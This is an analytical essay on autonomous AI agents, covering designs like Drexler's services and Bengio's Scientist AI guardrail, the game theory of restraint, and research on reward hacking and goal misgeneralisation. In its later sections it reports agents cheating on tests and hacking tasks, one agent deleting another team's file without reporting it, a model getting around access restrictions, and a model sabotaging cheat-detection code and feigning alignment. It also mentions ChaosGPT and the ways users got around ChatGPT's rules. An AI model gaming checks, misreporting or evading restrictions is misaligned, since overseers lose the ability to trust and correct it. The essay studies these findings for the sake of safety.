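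Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run and staffed entirely by AI. They expect AI to be far better than people at engineering but not much better at running the company, because the world is too chaotic for very elaborate plans to be worthwhile. Similarly, sophisticated weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but their advantage shrinks for forecasts further ahead.

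Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive tests from Swedish army entrance examinations. Doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, and mayors averaged 6.2. The chief executives nevertheless earned about three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. But these figures compare people with other people, so they are weak evidence about a system that could read every email in the company.

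Unpredictability also harms an agent that works out a hundred moves in advance and sticks to them more than it harms one that reacts quickly to each surprise. The second agent doesn't need to predict so far ahead, and its quick reactions become more valuable as surprises become more common. Soares's argument is about the ability to react, so Barak and Edelman's case against elaborate strategies only partly answers it.

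### What reinforcement learning has achieved since 2024

When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games and other simple settings. They argued that it might struggle elsewhere because, if a system is rewarded only at the end of a task and any step may lead to a dead end, its chance of earning the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5 per cent risk of a dead end at each step, a system would earn the reward in only about 6 of 1,000 attempts at a 100-step task. They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives.

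Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and agents have become much better at long tasks, as measured by METR's time horizons. Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of this improvement, because developers also improved the underlying models and the software around them. But the exponential obstacle has clearly not limited agents to tasks of a few minutes.

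The formula is still correct, but the risk per step can fall. A model that has learned from vast amounts of text makes fewer hopeless moves to begin with, so it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work. A coding agent can also restore earlier files and try something else, much as AlphaZero could return to earlier chess positions, which Barak and Edelman say helped it master the game. A company can't take back a product launch, so the obstacle they describe may remain serious for strategies that take years. A 12-hour programming task is short-term by their definition, so its completion doesn't refute their main thesis.

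Reasoning models also provide some support for Gwern's argument. Even when people use one purely as a tool, such as to answer a science question, it benefits from having learned which steps of thought to take. However, these steps are internal, like the attention mechanisms on his list. Barak has argued that, in models such as GPT-3.5, predicting text from a fixed collection took 99.9 per cent of the computing power used in training, and that the rest of the training only lightly adapted the model. That estimate predates reasoning models, but it suggests that a system can acquire much of its ability without acting.

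If Soares is right, systems that succeed at longer tasks should pursue their targets more steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined the other side of this, which is how models behave when they fail. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, as it would if the model consistently pursued the wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. On science questions and software repairs, this was true even between longer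 and shorter attempts at the same task, which scored about equally well. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Their results suggest that more capable systems don't become more consistent on every task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

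A model can become more reliable even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose its total error falls from 20 to 5 while variance's share rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The consistent part of the error falls from 10 to 1 and the erratic part, the variance, falls from 10 to 4, so the model hits its target more often. This is compatible with Soares's argument, which is about what success requires.

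Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear targets, and they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted reasonably well. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would become the main kind of error as models grow more capable, because a better-trained system would pursue the mistaken objective more reliably.

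## Whether the world could do without autonomous agents

People could avoid autonomous agents by finding another design with most of the same benefits, or by agreeing to go without them. Calling agents "unavoidable" gives both options too little attention, though neither seems likely to keep agents out of use altogether.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pictured superhuman AI as a large collection of services. Each would do one kind of task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited time and resources, then deliver the result and stop. Other services would develop and test new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost any job without containing a general agent.

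A firm that wants to reduce its travel costs could give that goal to one agent that keeps notes from week to week. Under Drexler's approach, it could instead ask one service to find waste in old invoices, another to suggest changes, and a third from a different supplier to look for flaws in the suggestions. A manager would pick a suggestion, and a booking service would apply it for a month on a fixed budget. The firm could then pursue its long-term goal without any of its AI systems having one.

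The booking service is still an agent, though a short-lived one. Drexler's design avoids general agents with persistent goals, but it doesn't avoid agents altogether.

Drexler accepts that somebody could connect the services into a general agent, and has written that dangerous superintelligent agents might emerge quite easily in such a world, perhaps unavoidably. He claims that people could also have very powerful AI in a more manageable form. Connecting the services is a commercial problem too. A human manager who passes work from one service to the next slows everything down, but a firm that uses software instead has rebuilt much of the agent it wanted to avoid.

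Since 2019 developers have mostly built general-purpose models rather than specialised ones. But a general model can still do bounded work, because each run can start with a fresh text and end when the task is done. Applied this way, Drexler's idea is more about how people use a model than how they build it.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to build a highly intelligent system, which he calls Scientist AI, that has no goals in the world. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he compares today's training methods to training an actor, who learns to imitate and please people. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say.

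*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the design, identifies three components of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world). It argues that dangerous agency requires all three, so a very intelligent system could still be safe if it had no goals and few ways to act.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in more detail, beginning with the training data. Suppose a candidate in a job interview says "I agree with you". An ordinary language model learns that people say this in interviews. For a Scientist AI, software would first rewrite the data to record only that the candidate said it. "The candidate agrees" would become a separate statement, which may be true or false.

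The central component, the Predictor, then estimates how probable such statements are. Suppose half of all candidates agree with the interviewer. Of those who agree, 95 per cent say so, but so do 60 per cent of those who disagree, because they want the job. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

P(agrees | says so) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

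The Predictor should therefore give a probability of about 61 per cent, regardless of which answer the user would prefer. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.

The Predictor's training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning it depends only on a fixed set of data and some starting assumptions. Developers may not reward the Predictor for anything that happens after people use its answers, or choose between two saved versions by comparing how accurate each was in use. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another.

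Bengio's most immediate use for such a system is as a guardrail that screens the actions of ordinary agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the action goes ahead, p₁, and if it doesn't, p₀. The guardrail blocks the action if the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold α:

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

For example, an agent might ask to delete some old backups, which would raise the chance of permanent data loss from 0.1 to 2 per cent. The deletion would score about 3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block it. The formula measures relative change, so an action that raised the chance of harm from 40 to 60 per cent would score only 0.8 and pass. Operators would need a stricter threshold for harms that are already likely.

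If it works in seconds, a guardrail of this kind could avoid much of the economic objection to human review. Bengio adds that a state-of-the-art agent would make a poor monitor because it might deceive people itself, which he compares to having a deceptive prison guard. He argues that predicting harm requires understanding but no goals.

### What LawZero has shown

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, and Canada and Germany have since promised it $300 million (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero will use the government money partly for an office in Berlin and for access to computing power in Canada.

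LawZero's main theoretical result so far is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors can be sorted, before any training, by how well they fit the data. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of fit, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

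Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would require the guardrail to miss many dangerous steps in a coordinated way. They expect C to be modest because nothing in the training rewards that pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody can measure either number without a finished system. They also specify what rewriting the data must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it. Their result does not cover deliberate misuse, attacks that hide instructions in a query, harm from several Predictors interacting, or honest mistakes due to a lack of data.

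In one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of open language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could easily identify the sentence where this had happened. The experiment tested existing models, so it is little evidence that a Scientist AI would work. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

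Even a perfect Predictor could become part of an agent. A short program could query it for the available action most likely to produce a chosen outcome, carry out that action, record the result and repeat the process. This adds back the "execute" step that Karnofsky wanted to leave out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't rule this out. They plan to put any agency the system needs into separate code that people can inspect, with the guardrail screening what it does.

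That would still be an improvement, because someone would have written the agent's final goal into the program, where an operator could read it. The Scientist AI therefore mainly addresses the second of the three claims, that some agents will have goals nobody chose. It does little to stop companies from building agents, and a very good predictor might make agents easier to build.

A Predictor would also have to keep up with the agents it screens. One that can't learn by acting gives up some of the advantages of trial and error, and if it fell far behind the agents, it couldn't reliably predict the results of their plans.

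### Why firms deploy agents they would rather hold back

Even if no design removes the demand for agents, people could still decide not to build them. But if each firm does what is best for itself, all of them may end up worse off. Suppose two firms must each choose whether to deploy autonomous agents. The table gives invented values for each outcome, first for firm A and then for firm B.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
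|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. Deploying is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both deploy and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

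Now suppose that any firm that deploys agents faces a liability cost, c. Deploying brings 4 − c if the other firm holds back and 2 − c if it also deploys. If c is above 1, holding back is better in both cases. With a cost of 1.5, a firm that deploys alone gets 2.5, when holding back would have brought it 3. One that deploys alongside its rival gets 0.5, when holding back would have brought it 1. Both firms then hold back, and neither pays. The cost only has to exceed what a firm gains by deploying, which could be far less than the harm to everyone else.

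Firms respond to the cost they expect. If only one harmful deployment in five leads to a payment, the payment has to be above 5 for the expected cost to exceed 1. The political scientist Dave Karpf raises a similar problem with proposals for independent monitors inside AI companies. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect because a government can impose serious penalties. In the game, monitoring without penalties leaves c at zero.

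Courts may not need an entirely new law for harm caused by AI agents. Roden (2026), in *What happens if an AI agent goes rogue and causes harm?*, reports a Harvard Law School lecturer's view that the law on dogs provides a framework. Traditionally, in English and American law, someone who keeps a wolf pays for any injury it causes, but a dog's owner generally pays only if they were careless or knew the dog was dangerous. If courts treated the most powerful agents like wolves, c would rise for those agents and stay low for an agent that books flights. But a firm would pay only if its agents caused harm, so a firm that trusted its agents would deploy them anyway.

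Rewarding firms for holding back would work as well as penalizing them for deploying. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If restraint attracted enough talent and customers to be worth more than 1 to a firm, the firm would gain by holding back even if no other firm did.

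Repetition can also help firms hold back. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each threatens to deploy permanently if the other does. If both hold back, each earns a profit of 3 a year, while a firm that deploys first earns 4 that year and 2 a year afterwards. The threat works if each firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. It fails if one year's lead could decide the contest.

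The table includes only the firms' gains. Customers might benefit greatly if both firms deployed, and in an ordinary market an agreement between rivals to withhold a better product would be a cartel. The argument for restraint therefore depends on harm to the public, which the table leaves out. The comparison with a cartel also suggests that governments should make the agreement, since companies that made it themselves might break competition law.

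Open-weight models are another omission. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. Bengio points out that users can also remove a model's safety measures by deleting code or retraining it. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones. A court could make a large company pay for its agents' mistakes, but it would struggle to find an anonymous user who had turned a downloaded model into an agent by running it in a loop.

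Courts in one country can't easily penalize a developer that a rival government protects. A government may also want agents for military reasons that outweigh any commercial penalty.

### Attempts at restraint

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by how much control people hand to the model. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance. They argue that the risks to people increase with each level, and that developers should not build systems at the top level.

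One historical example used to argue for a ban on autonomous agents is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping a person in charge of irreversible decisions more strongly than it supports a general ban.

Coding agents now routinely write and run new code. Many do so in a restricted folder or a sealed-off environment, so whether companies have ignored the proposal depends on how much those limits count.

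In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". This is close to what the game predicts, and the signatories work under that pressure themselves. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

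In September, Amodei went further and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and that the White House resisted it. Rivals who want to slow down together but not alone are in the position the table describes. But they risk little by supporting a joint slowdown while nobody can enforce one, so their statements don't prove that they would accept it.

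In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

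The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Much of the progress doesn't depend on when this run starts, because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay and other companies keep working. The estimate comes from a model, and from a group that wants a far longer slowdown, but it is a reason not to assume that delaying a training run delays AI by the same amount.

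Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably take an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.

Karpf doubts that companies will restrain themselves when doing so requires a real sacrifice. He observed in September that Amodei's worries hadn't led him to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, which went ahead in November. The training delay shows that a leading company will voluntarily make some sacrifice, but it is weak evidence that a company would make a large one.

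Microsoft has tried to limit how agents behave instead of how fast they improve. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft's draft rules for its own models, published in September, rank human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training at the time of the report, so the draft shows what the company intends but not whether its models will comply.

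### Profitable technologies that people restrained

Regulation can sometimes overcome competitive pressure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that new technologies tend towards profitable uses, but that regulation can change which uses are profitable. The best example is probably CFCs, chemicals that companies sold for refrigerators and aerosol cans. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs because they destroy the ozone layer, and later agreed to end production entirely. They also restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, which made refusing to join less attractive.

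It helped that chemical companies could sell substitutes and that scientists could detect cheating from a distance. Air samples revealed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen after 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Biologists chose a different kind of restraint in 1974, when a group of them called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on conditions for resuming, with stronger containment for riskier work. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in 1976. The pause succeeded in introducing limits, but it would have failed if the aim had been to prevent the technology, because genetic engineering still grew into a large industry.

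The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons shows the risk of agreements without inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which inspections might have exposed. Bengio's own example of restraint is geoengineering, which people have largely avoided because they can't yet predict its effects on the climate well enough. But few companies were losing much money by avoiding it, so it is a poor test of whether restraint can survive competition.

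AI agents lack some of the features that made CFCs easy to control. An agent can run on ordinary rented computers, where its activity may look like that of any other software, and no test comparable to air sampling would reveal it. Substitutes are more promising, because if bounded services and screened agents did most of what customers wanted, governments could restrict the rest while giving up much less.

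Training the most capable models is also easier to observe than running an agent, because it requires specialised chips and very large data centres. Governments could plausibly track a few dozen such sites, but not everyone who turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop.

### Limits on the most capable agents

People already build agents, and experience with other technologies gives little hope of reversing that. Governments and companies may well be able to limit the most capable agents in scope, lifetime or access, which is a much less ambitious goal than preventing anyone from building agents.

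A limit on scope restricts what an agent can do. An AI travel agent could have a payment card that the bank caps at £400, with no access to the traveller's other cards. A limit on lifetime shuts the agent down when its task is finished and requires a person to review any notes before the next run. To limit access, a developer could keep a model's parameters private and offer the strongest version only to customers it has checked.

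The world could keep agents under any of these limits, but each removes something that customers may want, such as an assistant that remembers last year's trips. The only developer to impose them can therefore lose business to the others, as in the two-firm game. Limits on the leading companies' models would hold back a given level of capability only until open-weight developers reached it, unless the rules applied to them too.

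## How agents come to pursue goals nobody chose

Limits on scope, lifetime and access reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't determine what it tries to achieve. An agent can end up with an unintended goal because developers scored it on the wrong thing in training, or because it learned something else even though they scored it on the right thing. It may also set itself a subgoal that its operator would have forbidden. In other cases, a person may choose a harmful goal for an agent, though the developer and the people harmed did not choose it.

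### Scores that reward the wrong behaviour

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, points out that reinforcement learning can improve a model only in ways that raise its score. An attempt that fools the scoring program therefore counts as a success.

Suppose a coding model earns a point whenever its program passes a set of tests, and its honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time. In 1 per cent of attempts it instead writes a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, which always passes. A simple model of training is that each round changes the odds of cheating in proportion to how well it scores:

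new odds of cheating = old odds × (average score for cheating ÷ average score for honest work)

The odds of cheating start at 1 to 99 and more than triple each round. After five rounds the model cheats in 81 per cent of attempts, and after ten it almost always does. If honest attempts passed 90 per cent of the time, cheating would still make up less than 3 per cent of attempts after ten rounds. Real training is noisier, but it favours cheating for the same reason, most strongly on tasks the model finds hard.

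Training can't strengthen a cheat that the model never tries. This protects weak models more than strong ones, because strong models will find more ways to cheat.

The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. *Rogue AIs*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, describes the case. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game also gave points for hitting targets on the course. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished, but it scored more than it could have by racing.

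### Goals that happened to fit the training

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its score rewards the right one. Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. If a maze has three keys and ten chests, the agent should pick up every key, because each one opens another chest. An agent that values keys for their own sake therefore scores as well as one that values open chests. But in a maze with ten keys and three chests, seven of the keys are useless. The trained agent went on collecting keys in mazes like this and ignored the chests.

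This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Including mazes with too many keys in the training can fix this, because the two goals then earn different scores. This fix fails if the agent has learned to pursue the approval of whatever scores it, because that goal earns a high score in every training situation.

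In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this goal in intermediate versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These versions came from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents for one copy implied that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and those for the other implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

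| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken the promise more often in the second case, because there the leadership wanted the task finished. Both versions broke it less often in that case, and the difference was much larger for the late version, which often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

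The researchers used training to change the models' beliefs because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may recognise a test and behave accordingly. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party in each case. But the increase over training varied by task, and the experiment doesn't show how the version of o3 that OpenAI released would have behaved. Safety training might remove the tendency or just teach the model what graders reward in safety tests, and it would be hard to tell which had happened.

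### Subgoals on the way to an assigned goal

A well-trained system with a reasonable assigned goal can also form unwanted subgoals while pursuing it. In an extreme example from Bengio, someone asks an AI to fix climate change without making clear what counts as harm, and the AI designs a virus that kills much of humanity.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a real example on a much smaller scale. A model was working on a public benchmark, and its operators had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, a step where earlier models had given up. The conflicting instructions are a partial excuse, but an employee who faced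 the same restrictions would probably have asked someone.

Reinforcement learning can train a model to pursue subgoals out of habit. *Rogue AIs* describes an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment in which the hiders earned points only for staying hidden. They learned to build shelters from objects in the room, although building earned no points. Over time, a subgoal like this can become a goal in itself, much as some people come to want money for its own sake. The essay calls this speculative for advanced AI, but the agent that collected useless keys is a simple example.

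### People who supply the goal

Bengio thinks the quickest way to get a dangerous AI is for someone to build one on purpose. That takes only an instruction and a system capable enough to carry it out, even if nothing went wrong in training. In 2023 an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but models at that time could do little more.

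Developers train their models to refuse such goals, but Bengio points out that users found ways around ChatGPT's rules within months of its release. *Rogue AIs* adds that a malicious person would have a reason to leave the agent unsupervised, since restrictions make it less effective.

Open-ended goals can cause trouble without any malice. The instruction "make as much money as you can" has no natural end or stated limit, unlike "book a flight to Lisbon for under £400". The person who gives the open-ended instruction chooses the final goal but leaves almost every subgoal to the agent.

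### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic presented evidence that cheating can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. If it does, developers can't treat it as just a quality problem. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where the cheats worked.

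The model learned to cheat, as expected. It would also cooperate with malicious users and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs. Safety training with ordinary chat questions made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

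Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and more varied safety training also helped. The most surprising remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. The model still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere, presumably because it was no longer learning to break rules. Højmark and colleagues describe this technique as only a partial remedy.

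The researchers supplied the cheats and picked the vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread but not how often it does in normal training. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Changing what the model believed about the grader moved its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

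### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios and covering 20 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
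| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. The test defines cheating broadly, to include crossing a boundary as well as tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

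Cheating rates for three of Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so developers probably have considerable influence over how much their models cheat. But these rates don't measure how often agents cheat at work, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios to test for cheating.

Tests have also found cheating in hacking exercises, where a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 such tasks and had every run audited. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time but solved only 26.1 per cent of the tasks legitimately. In the other passes they cheated, for instance by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the testing system's files. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested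 five models on similar tasks, that all five cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

Some apparent cheating may reflect unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that he was testing its ability to play chess against a very strong program. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, and it didn't use the engine in any of five further games. The first instructions left room for a model with tools to count them as part of its ability, although its silence about the engine is harder to excuse.

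Kouremetis found that clearer instructions helped less on the hacking tasks. A detailed list of prohibited behaviour, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than without the warning.

Removing the opportunity to cheat may be more effective. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the function that scored the work. Simple changes that made the shortcuts harder to use reduced cheating by 87.7 per cent, and the models completed as many tasks as before. However, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found that models which almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. This is to be expected if training favours whatever scores best, because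 when a model rarely finds an honest solution, cheating is more likely to score best.

### What makes a goal last

Training can build a goal into a model's parameters, and that goal is then present in every copy of the model until someone retrains it. Other goals exist only as text, in an instruction or a saved note, and last as long as agents keep reading that text. An operator can remove a goal stored as text by deleting the files, but this doesn't remove a goal built in by training.

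An agent may drift from its goal within a single run as the text it is working from grows longer. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated trading job, then pressured them to pursue a different one. All the models drifted to some extent, though the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. The models also became more likely to copy patterns in the earlier text as it grew longer.

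Those models are now old. The newer OpenAI model that posted to GitHub was very persistent, but OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. A persistent agent that forgets a restriction but remembers its task becomes less constrained the longer it works. When OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, it behaved acceptably for longer.

Saved memory and handovers can extend a goal beyond one run. Suppose an agent keeps a company's travel costs low, and each week it leaves notes for the agent that replaces it. The notes will always include the savings target, because the work depends on it. A rule against booking flights before 6 a.m. may come up only rarely, so an agent could easily leave it out. If each handover has a 2 per cent chance of losing the rule, there is a 64 per cent chance that it will be gone after 50 handovers.

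Agents can also pick up bad habits from shared records. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. The rate was 94 per cent among agents who saw a cheat that had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

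The habit also carried over to a new task. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The agents picked up the habit without retraining, so an operator who reviews only the model could miss it. But clearing the record and starting new agents should remove most of the effect, which wouldn't work for a habit acquired in training.

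### Consistent and erratic failures

An agent can cheat occasionally without having a goal of cheating. Hägele and colleagues give reasons to doubt that current models steadily pursue any wrong aim. They found that models' errors become more erratic the longer the models work. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time. They also argue that language models don't consistently pursue one goal by default, and that developers would have to work hard to make them do so.

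The distinction between bias and variance matters for cheating too. Their formula attributes 80 per cent of the error to variance if an agent cheats in one of five repeats of a scenario, and all of it to bias if the agent cheats in all five. An average over many scenarios can't separate the two cases, because a rate of 20 per cent could come from occasional cheating in all of them or constant cheating in a fifth. Hoang's chess games are clearer, because a model that uses an engine 20 times out of 20 is not failing at random.

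Erratic errors are also easier to reduce than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging would therefore do little to correct a model that always takes the same shortcut, and it is impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

The researchers divide bias itself into two parts:

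bias = (behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

The first part covers a model that fails to learn what its training rewarded, as in goal misgeneralisation, and the second covers a flawed score. The tasks in this study had clear targets, so its results provide little evidence about models trained on scores that reward cheating.

### Understanding a value and acting on it

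Many older arguments about misaligned AI assume that people would have to write human values as a formula. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad thinks language models have made such mistakes much less likely. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that these models understand morality well and so are less prone to exploit a badly worded goal.

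Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, which refused to infect anyone and explained that its aim would be to end suffering. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests. Thorstad concludes that the famous examples of misgeneralisation depend heavily on the systems being very simple, and that models make a narrower range of mistakes as they train on more of human knowledge.

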